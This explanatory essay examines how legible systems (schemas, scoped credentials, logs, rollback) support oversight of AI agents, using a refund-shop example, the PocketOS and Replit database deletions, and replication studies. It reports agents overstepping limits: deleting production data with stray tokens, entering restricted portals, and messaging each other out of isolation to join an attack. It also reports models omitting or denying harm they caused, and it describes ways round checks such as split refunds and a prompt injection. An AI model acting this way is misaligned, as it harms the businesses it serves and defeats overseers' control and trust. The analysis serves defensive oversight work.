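# Legible organisational infrastructure and the oversight of AI agents

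## What does it mean for an organisation's systems to be legible?

An organisation's systems are legible to an overseer when a responsible person or a monitoring program can read and check their state, their rules and the changes that happen in them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software to call and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims, write code and move money, and the agents work through software that the organisation runs or rents, such as an order database, a payment service or a mailing system. Much of the research on safe agents tries to train the model to follow instructions and resist manipulation, while other work deals with the organisation's systems. How far the oversight of agents depends on legible systems is disputed.

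### From a customer's message to a payment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model.

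Each such action is a tool call, a single request with named arguments sent to a piece of software. The software's API is the documented set of requests it accepts from other programs. A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a request or record. The software also requires a credential, a key or token that shows on whose authority the request is made, and it usually records what happened in a log.

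Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. The shop makes 500 refunds a day averaging $80, so about $40,000 goes back to customers daily. It has two rules: no refund may exceed what the customer paid, and a person must approve any refund above $200. The agent moves money with a single tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason)`. In the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification for connecting models to software, the shop's server could describe that tool to the model like this:

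```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
  }
}
```

A customer writes that one of two lamps arrived broken. The harness gives the model this message, the shop's refund policy and the list of tools. The model calls a reading tool to look up the order, and the database returns a record showing that the customer paid $120 for two lamps and that they were delivered. The model then calls `issue_refund` with the order number, 60 and "damaged". The harness attaches the shop's credential and sends the request. The server checks the arguments against the schema, and would reject the call if the amount were missing or not a number.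 The call passes, the payment service sends $60 to the customer's card, a new entry appears in the log and the model writes an apology. All this can happen in a few seconds without anyone at the shop looking at it.

The schema contains neither of the shop's two rules. It requires a number but cannot compare that number with what the customer paid for the order, because that figure is in the database. Agents commonly receive such rules as prose. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, simulates a shop using databases, APIs and a written policy. In the later version that *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses, the model receives 15 retail tools as schemas and a separate 1,158-word policy.

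A call can satisfy every schema and still break the policy. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a case from the same simulated shop. A customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The agent offered the Mastercard refund anyway, and the customer accepted. A gate, a program between the model and the tools, blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model.

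### What legible infrastructure consists of

Four elements matter to an agent's overseer. One is a specified interface, which documents the requests the software accepts, what each one does and when it fails. For example, *Create a refund*, a page in the payment company Stripe's manual, states that the call raises an error if the charge has already been fully refunded or the request exceeds the amount left to refund. A shop that uses this service with one charge per order has its first rule enforced automatically.

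Schemas are another element, and they matter as much for stored records as for requests. If `reason` is free text, the shop's records will describe damaged lamps as "broken", "smashed" and "arrived in bits". A fixed list of values lets the shop count the damaged lamps.

Permissions determine what each credential allows. The Model Context Protocol lets a server show each caller only the tools that its credential covers. But hiding a tool does little if the agent's key is also the finance team's master key. The risk then depends on the credential's reach, meaning the most harm that someone could do with it.

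The remaining element is business-level observability, which means being able to see effects on orders, money, stock and customers as well as whether calls succeeded. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, notes that traditional observability covers the health of infrastructure and applications, and adds business outcomes for AI. If the shop's average refund gradually rose from $80 to $110, the shop would lose an extra $15,000 each day while every call succeeded and the technical dashboard showed no problem.

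People overseeing an agent need these elements to constrain it, audit it and roll back what it did. The $200 rule is weakest as a constraint when it is prompt-only, meaning the policy text just asks the model to bring in a person for larger refunds. It is stronger when it is code-checked, meaning the server refuses a larger refund that has no approval. It is strongest when it is capability-bound, meaning the agent's credential cannot issue a larger refund and only a staff member's can. Auditing means reconstructing which agent did what, on whose authority and on what information. Rolling back means restoring the earlier state, or offsetting the damage where that is impossible.

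The jobs depend on one another. OpenAI's 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommends that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Most of the shop's refunds can be reviewed only afterwards, since the average is far below $200. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it does and have enough control over its behaviour. It points out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. The shop could therefore lose the $15,000 even if its manager had a pause button.

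### Legible to whom?

"Legible" can also mean legible to the agent rather than to the overseer, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Systems are legible to the agent when it can read and operate them without guessing. For example, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that arranged its code primarily for its coding agent to read.

The refund schema above falls short here because it gives no unit for `amount`. Stripe's API represents a charge of $10.99 as 1099, so an agent that sends 60 to such a service, intending to refund $60, refunds 60 cents.

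Suppose the shop fixes that by stating the unit, listing the allowed reasons and returning helpful error messages, and the agent now works smoothly. But employees and the agent all issue refunds under one shared key. The log records only a time and a success code, and the order record changes to "refunded" with no amount, reason or name. The system is legible to the agent but nearly opaque to the manager, who cannot even tell the agent's refunds from the staff's.

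A system can also be legible to an overseer but hard for an agent to use. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes two ways to make the same refund, a dashboard for people and an API for programs. In the dashboard, an employee who picks "Other" as the reason must add a note. A shop could make all its refunds this way and record a reason and a name for each one. The overseer could then read everything, including an agent's mistakes, but an agent without access to the API would have to work from images of the screens and guess what each menu does.

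Good tooling for agents is weak evidence of good oversight, though the two overlap. Stating the unit of a figure, for example, helps both agents and the people overseeing them. A shared schema does not guarantee a shared meaning. Reid and colleagues observe that two organisations can exchange a field labelled "authorised" and each act on a different understanding of it. They also warn that optimising agents for performance may lead to reasoning and messages that people can no longer follow. This warning is about the legibility of the agent's own activity, which is what OpenAI meant by the term in 2023. An agent can explain its activity clearly even when the organisation's records are hard to follow.

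The term "legibility" comes from political science. In his late-1990s book *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott used it for the way governments standardise names, measures and land registers so that officials can count, tax and control. Some local knowledge is lost in the process. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he used a road in Connecticut to distinguish two kinds of legibility. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work perfectly for them, but an ambulance dispatcher, who may face several Durham Roads, needs "Route 77".

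### Infrastructure outside the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the general case for working outside the model. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. This excludes the memory and computing power an agent needs to run. They compare training the model to driver education, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They consider both useful but expect training alone to fall short, partly because it is hard to make a model withstand deliberate manipulation and because a business may want assurance from another source.

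They give this infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party, for instance by binding the agent to a legal identity. Interaction infrastructure shapes what agents do, through separate channels for agent traffic or through "oversight layers", which detect when someone should intervene and enable them to do so. Response infrastructure detects and remedies harm through incident reports and rollbacks. They imagine a company staffed largely by agents, where managers review the agents' work, at least one person is accountable for each agent, and mistaken changes to pay or internal data are easy to undo.

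In the shop, attribution would let the manager see which agent sent the $60 and under whose authority, shaping would halt a $250 refund until somebody approved it, and remedying would find and reverse wrong refunds. These three functions are close to auditing, constraining and rolling back. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, includes them in its survey of academic proposals.

Much of the catalogue concerns the internet at large, and an identifier for agents is of little use until other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues note, however, that oversight layers and rollbacks help even if few others adopt them. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the tools that help users control agents, such as limited and revocable permissions, previews and undo functions, because customers want controllable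 agents. He adds that default spending limits could still be too high. The thesis about legible infrastructure concerns the underlying databases, keys and logs that any such tool must work with, since an undo function, for example, cannot restore an amount that no system recorded.

### Helpful, necessary or sufficient?

The thesis comes in three strengths, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

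The mildest version of the claim is that legible structure helps. With the same agent and the same tasks, better-specified systems should lead to fewer harmful actions, or to harm that people notice sooner and reverse more fully. Researchers can test this by running the refund agent on a few thousand requests with and without a gate and counting the wrong refunds. It would count against the claim if the gate made no difference, or if the difference vanished as models improved. The *LedgerAgent* trace shows how a gate catches an error, but it is a single case, so it can't establish how often an agent needs one.

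A stronger version makes legible structure necessary for oversight. Kumar and Jha (2026) come close to this in *The Missing Layer*, where they write that any deployed oversight system must contain five layers: legibility, specification, mediation between the agent and what it can affect, evaluation and escalation. They argue that readable logs only provide data, and somebody still has to write down in checkable form what counts as wrong. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Access lists, approval gates and audit logs were developed around people, who are also restrained by their judgement, social norms and professional accountability. A clerk asked to refund $4,000 for a lamp does not need a rule against it. Agents lack those implicit restraints, the paper argues, so their rules must be explicit and computable. It cites a study of 2,303 files that give agents their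 working context, of which only 14.5% specified security or governance constraints. That figure is ambiguous, since the missing rules may be in code or in permissions.

The claim that legibility is necessary for oversight would also be true by definition if "legible" meant whatever lets an overseer constrain, audit and roll back an agent's actions. Defining legibility by the four elements makes the claim testable. A counterexample would be an organisation with undocumented interfaces, free-text records and broad credentials that still kept an agent within bounds, knew what it had done and corrected its mistakes. Clerks might achieve this by checking every refund before it went out. At two minutes each, 500 refunds a day would take nearly 17 hours of work, which is expensive but would be oversight, though even the clerks would need to see what each customer had paid. Incidents where overseers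 were present and willing, but failed because they could not see or limit what the agent was doing, would support the claim.

Few people defend the strongest version, that legible structure is sufficient. Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure "not itself a complete solution" and describe it as a platform for policies and norms. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that checks on single calls can miss the violations organisations care about, such as data leaks, because these depend on sequences of actions. An agent in the shop could split a $350 refund into two of $175, and neither would reach a human approver. OpenAI adds that an agent barred from an action might persuade a person to take it instead, for example by emailing a colleague in finance.

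Kumar and Jha describe a hypothetical case at a financial firm, where an AI assistant could only draft emails and its reasoning was readable in the logs. The assistant followed an instruction planted in a news story and drafted advice telling a client to wire money to an attacker's account, and a busy manager sent it. Nobody had written a checkable rule allowing news to inform summaries but not to produce recommendations. A defender of sufficiency can reply that this case, like the split refund, only shows that somebody should have specified one more rule. Answering that reply would require a case in which serious harm occurred even though the relevant rule existed and worked as written, and the overseer could see its effects.

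## What do incidents show about the systems around the agent?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, and the database's host, Railway, both published accounts. The case is directly relevant to the thesis because the agent deleted the database through a clearly specified interface.

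### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes before customers see them. A credential there did not match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database at Railway. It needed an API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. This deleted the volume, which held production data (the records customers were using), in nine seconds.

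On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Cursor's instructions told the model never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. These rules existed only in the prompt, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, because the request identified the volume by a string of characters and didn't name an environment. But a model writes such an explanation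 after it acts, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the action.

### Where the two accounts differ

Information Age reports that Railway gave its side four days after the deletion, in a post by one of its engineers. In that post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the stray token, the single request and the immediate deletion, but disagrees about the available tokens, the backups and the recovery.

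Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. According to Railway's *Public API* page, a user who selects "No workspace" when creating a token gets the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the narrower choice was not obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token for PocketOS's production project might still have deleted the same volume, even if Crane had meant it only for domains.

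Crane says Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. These accounts can both be true. Crane complained that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS therefore spent most of a weekend unable to plan around a usable copy that existed.

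Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports instead that a three-month gap remains. PocketOS had such a gap before the recovery, when it was running on the old backup, so the outlet may have confused the two stages.

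### A clear interface and a master key

Railway's API was well specified. It uses GraphQL, a format in which the server publishes the type of every request and argument. The `volumeDelete` request took a volume's ID and deleted that volume, and the documentation described the effect on backups. This made the API legible to the agent, which composed a correct call. PocketOS lacked both a credential with narrow permissions and a way to undo the deletion.

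In August 2025, Railway (2025) announced that deleted volumes would enter a 48-hour grace period during which the owner could restore them with one click. For the next eight months, this applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The API still deleted volumes immediately, which was the behaviour deployment scripts relied on. The grace period therefore protected an employee who clicked the wrong button, but not a program that sent the wrong request, such as an agent using an API token.

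The refund shop could fail in the same way. Suppose its agent can also run commands on a computer where somebody has left the finance team's payment key in a settings file. Even if `issue_refund` had a perfect schema and a $200 limit checked in code, the agent could use the key to request a $4,000 refund directly from the payment service, with both the tool and the service working as documented.

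### Do predefined tools rule it out?

Railway has since closed the gap between its two routes by making volume deletions through the API wait 48 hours too. In its changelog for 1 May, Railway (2026) gives the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The company also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to review how it presents tokens. These changes would probably have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption, since Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

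Abdelwahab makes a bolder claim about Railway's remote Model Context Protocol server. He writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers a set of predefined tools.

Railway's documentation does not support this. Its page for the remote server lists tools that redeploy a service and delete feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off. One of the sample requests is to redeploy a service in production. Railway says that it marks the tools that change things as destructive, and that client programs that respect the mark will ask the user before running them. A client that ignores the mark can run them without asking. One of the marked tools, `railway-agent`, passes a request to Railway's own agent, so the predefined list includes access to a second language model. Abdelwahab says, though, that this second agent stages destructive operations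 for the user to review.

Other tool servers for Railway show that calling a tool "predefined" gives little assurance that it is safe. A directory entry for the company's local server, *Railway MCP*, lists a `remove_service` tool that returns a preview and then requires the argument `confirm: true`. Because an agent fills in its own arguments, it may be able to confirm its own request unless the client intervenes. An unofficial server in the Glama directory has a predefined, typed `volume_delete` tool that takes only a volume ID and deletes the volume, as the PocketOS agent did.

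The bigger problem with the claim is that nobody had confined the PocketOS agent to a list of tools. It could run commands and read files, and one of those files contained a token. Railway's remote server helps here because it uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the client can access. I expect those features to help more than the predefined list.

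### Rebuilding incidents without the hazard

PocketOS is a single case, and two companies with a lot at stake supplied most of the evidence. Other deletions look similar. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes cloud infrastructure, and took down the production systems of DataTalks.Club.

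A report like these can identify a cause but cannot show that the harm would not have happened without it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system built to test such causes. Starting from 253 reports, it produced 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication simulates the agent's surroundings and contains the hazard identified in the report as the cause. Nearly all have a matched control, which is meant to be identical except for the absence of the hazard. A model attempts the same task several times in both versions, and a program then inspects the files, records or accounts to determine whether harm occurred.

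For a model *M*, a hazard *H* and a harm *h*, the effect they estimate is

τ<sub>*M*</sub> = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard in, and the second is the probability when they take it out. "Do" means that they set the hazard themselves, as in a randomised trial, instead of waiting for it to turn up. If the difference is above zero, the hazard causes harm for that model in that setting.

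In the Replit replication, the user asks the model to fix a broken search in a demo application during a declared code freeze. Previews, tests and the live site all use one database, as documented in a README file. Running the tests, the normal way to check a fix, rebuilds a table in that database and wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

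The five models behind that average differed widely. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, wiped nothing in 66 sessions. In the same setting, two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped and asked for permission.

Before testing any model, Wang and colleagues checked the controls by running a scripted reckless program, which had to cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control. They also compared the two versions' files, tools and prompts. In seven replications no control passed this comparison, so part of the effect measured in those replications may come from other differences between the versions.

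Across all the replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, where the hazard was present, and in at most 1% of control sessions, where it was absent. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference of about 18 percentage points. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, produced usable results on 63 replications. In those, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

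The paper's most prominent figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, needs careful reading because it combines different kinds of result. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 replications, older or weaker models did so in another 23, and another 16 worked only after the researchers adjusted the replication. One of the 23 involved a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that an agent had made in the wrong unit. None of the five current models repeated that error, so some hazards do fade as models improve.

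Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. These shares depend on the sample. The replications were very varied and the models were all recent and capable, so a wider range of models would have explained more. Still, the result suggests that an organisation has more to gain from removing a hazard from its systems than from choosing between current models.

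Stray credentials are one such hazard. One of the replicated incidents involved an OpenAI agent that got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began investigating in September 2026. In ROGUE-AI's version of this incident, the browser held a saved sign-in for a restricted part of the portal. The models used it to enter that part in 14 of 15 incident sessions and did not enter it in any of the 30 control sessions. As at PocketOS, the agent had access to a working credential that nobody had meant for the task.

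### Mostly without an attacker

Much research on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Of the 199 incidents in this catalogue that qualified for replication, 72 caused harm outside a test, and only two of those were prompt injections. Nobody attacked the agent in 62 of the 72. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on commercial products involved an attacker.

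The most common causes among the 72 incidents were acting on the wrong target (23), such as the wrong database or recipient, and unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have held for confirmation. Organisations can address both by separating test systems from live ones or by requiring approval. However, the cause labels come from language models and are rough. When another model relabelled the incidents, it assigned the same cause to 55 of them.

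A hazard can be nearly invisible to the agent. Apple's iCloud can move a file's contents to the cloud and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. In one incident, an agent reorganising a user's documents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code both repeated this in all six sessions, although they caused no harm in nine other replications of destructive actions. A placeholder could pass the check that the user had provided. The agent had followed a sensible procedure, but the file system listed files whose contents were no longer on the computer.

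### Which defences held

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some defences, they built a variant in which the harmful action takes a different form, to see whether the defence still caught it. The table totals the results for the five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions when the action took another form |
|---|---|---|
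| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, scoped credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little. The tool checks also mix code-checked rules with capability-bound ones, which makes them less useful for this question because an allowlist and a missing permission can fail in quite different ways.

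The jump from 4% to 28% is the most useful result in the table. Many of the checks tested the form of an action rather than its effect. One blocked web addresses that a site had marked off limits, but when the researchers moved the same data to an unmarked address, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another scanned outgoing messages for account balances but let them through in an attached spreadsheet. A refund split into smaller amounts gets past the shop's $200 limit in the same way.

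A check can work very well if it covers the right thing. In another replication, a tool changed after the user approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call.

Confirmation has a perfect score, but the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired or careless. A shop manager facing dozens of approval requests a day will do worse. The effect of confirmation on task completion is also unclear. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it.

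In a replication of a real incident, a rule in the prompt failed to stop agents from messaging each other. During OpenAI's security evaluations in July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated environments found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. A configuration file mentioned a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there. When the file mentioned a read-only server instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, the prompt included a rule against messaging other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That prompt also contained a sentence about scoring, so the result can't be compared directly with the first run. The researchers advise keeping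 shared services out of such environments.

### Warnings that name the hazard

The most surprising result came from a simple measure, adding a note after every tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, the note stated that the tests drop the production database. The researchers tried this on the 7 to 11 replications that each model had failed most often, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. With the note, harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 62% or less for the other four models.

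The note's wording mattered. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate of harm stayed between 83% and 98%. It was between 58% and 82% with a note that stated the fact but not its consequence, and between 67% and 80% when the user's message repeated the rule. A safe way to do the task, such as a command that runs the tests on a temporary database, barely helped unless the task mentioned it.

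Making information available to an agent is therefore not always enough to prevent harm. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent had already read an output that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty files. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its text. In a separate test, the researchers went back to the harmful step in each session and let the model choose again, with and without a warning. Even when the warning came immediately before the step, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it in 22 of 49 sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49.

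Somebody also has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it. The researchers knew that the tests wiped the live database because they had built the trap. The refund shop could attach a note to an order saying that the bank has already returned the customer's money and that a refund would pay them twice, but only if it has a record of what the bank returned, linked to the order. With that record, it could also have the server refuse the refund, which would protect the shop from models that ignore warnings.

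### Why incidents do not give a rate

ROGUE-AI deliberately placed models in situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so its 18% harm rate does not measure how often agents cause harm in their work overall. Most models attempted each version only three times, and all of them ran in the same simple harness, except for the two commercial products used in ten replications. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, including one version of a Terraform deletion. Reports of these incidents usually include the command that caused the harm but leave out the conversation that led to it.

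Reports also often quote the agent itself, and the ROGUE-AI results are a reason to treat these statements with caution. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its closing message in 77 of the 136 sessions where it had caused some, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The PocketOS agent did admit what it had done, and Railway independently confirmed the token and the request.

Some incidents blamed on AI agents did not involve one. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources were anonymous, and the broadcaster, TV4, spoke only of a technical breakdown. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, that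 AI had played no part and that a backup had failed. I know of no independent investigation. A working backup would have saved the season whatever the cause of the deletion, so the case is still evidence about infrastructure, though very little can be learned from it about agents.

Wang and colleagues found that the sources contradicted only two of the 253 reports, one of which was the Swedish story. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Coverage of PocketOS has similar flaws. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a news report, dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, which was a Saturday, and ends with PocketOS still running on its old backup. Railway later reversed the data loss, but anyone relying on that page would count it as permanent.

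The larger gap is in what nobody reports. If the PocketOS agent had found a token that could only edit domains, Railway would have refused the request and Crane would have had no incident to report. Such near misses are the evidence one would want for judging whether narrow credentials work, but they rarely become public. The total number of agent actions is also missing, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Twenty wrong refunds in a month would be about 0.1% of refunds for a shop that made 15,000, but 20% for one that made 100.

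*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Realised harm accounts for 184 records, or 38%. Of these, 179 come from the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and only five come from the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many researchers' findings the registry happens to include.

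In the narrower group where a generative AI agent itself took the action, the share is 81 of 336 (24%), or 40% without the ten largest sources. The authors warn against using any of these figures as failure rates or as evidence of how well controls work. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

The two catalogues also differ in how often an attacker was involved. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 real-world harms (86%), whereas only 34 of the 81 cases in the registry's group (42%) were failures without an adversary. Definitions probably explain part of the gap, because Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately. The claim that most harm has no attacker is therefore less secure than their figure suggests, though both catalogues contain many failures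 without one. Tests often neglect these failures. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues compared with their registry, depend on an attacker.

The registry can't show whether organisations with better-specified systems have fewer incidents. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether a control held or failed, and no record establishes what access the agent's tools had.

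## Do clearer interfaces and schemas reduce an agent's mistakes?

Experiments can test whether clearer interfaces reduce an agent's mistakes, a question that incident reports leave open. Researchers can rewrite a tool's description without changing the tool, then count the agent's errors.

### From a description to a call

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that the shop's server follows, a model sees each tool's name, description and schema, but not the code behind it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Docs to Descriptions* that the model therefore chooses a tool mostly by how well its description matches the request. The shop's model picks `issue_refund` because the tool's description, "Refund all or part of an order", resembles what the customer wants.

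*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes how harnesses differ in turning the model's output into a tool call. Some use schema-constrained decoding, which blocks text that would break the schema as the model generates it, so the model can hardly leave out a required field. Others let the model write freely and extract the call afterwards. When a call is invalid, the harness may report it, repair it or ask the model to try again. The number of invalid calls therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

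A tool call, such as a shop agent's request to refund a customer, can go wrong in three ways. A *malformed* call breaks the schema, for example by omitting the order number or giving the amount as "sixty dollars" where the schema requires a number. A *failed* call fits the schema, but the software can't carry it out, perhaps because no such order exists or because the customer has already had a full refund. In both cases the shop gets an error message and no refund is issued. A *wrong* call fits the schema and runs, but it is a mistake. If the agent refunds $60 on another customer's order, the payment service still returns a success code, and nothing in the exchange looks unusual.

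### Schemas against prose

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether schemas help when they contain no extra information. They wrote one master definition of each tool and generated both a prose description and a JSON Schema from it, so both stated the same fields, types and limits. A third version added detailed error messages that named the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose faults in a small simulated software system by searching logs, reading settings and running tests, within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Eight tasks, three random seeds and the four step limits gave 276 usable runs.

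| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Failed calls | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong or pointless calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Schemas cut malformed calls by almost a third, but the total number of errors barely changed. The step limits averaged about seven, so this agent made an error on nearly every call, whichever version it read. A call that fails the format check isn't counted as a wrong action, so cutting malformed calls can raise the number of wrong actions even if the model's judgement is no worse.

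This is weak evidence. Sigdel and Baral used a single model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It completed no task in any condition, so the study can't show whether fewer malformed calls lead to more finished work. The detailed error messages made no difference, possibly because the model was too small to use them.

By contrast, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) tested a related question on a larger scale. Its replication across 14 models supports an earlier finding that models call tools more accurately in ordinary language than in JSON. The proposed explanation is that following a format uses capacity the model needs for the task. If so, it would make sense to let the model answer in plain language but keep the schema, since a program can translate the answer into a typed request and check it before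 any money moves.

### What tool descriptions leave out

Most schemas that agents use cover types and little else. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 datasets and found 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets gave a tool's name and purpose, and 13 gave the types of its inputs. Only five described what the returned values mean, and only two stated when an agent may or may not call the tool. The shop's refund schema is similarly incomplete because it gives no unit for `amount`.

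Published tools also contain plain errors. Wang, Li and colleagues checked the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73%, wrong explanations of a parameter in 3,449 (32%) and no description of the return value in 3,093 (29%). Schemas can be faulty too. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes 16 issues in which developers had declared or registered a tool incorrectly, for instance with the wrong parameter definitions.

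Such defects affect which tool a model picks. When Wang, Li and colleagues altered descriptions one quality at a time, a clear statement of purpose changed selection by 11.6% and accuracy by 8.8%. Among interchangeable servers, where chance would give each 20% of selections, the model picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time. This measures which tool the model picks, not whether the call was right. A badly built or malicious tool with a polished description would presumably have the same advantage.

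### Does better documentation help?

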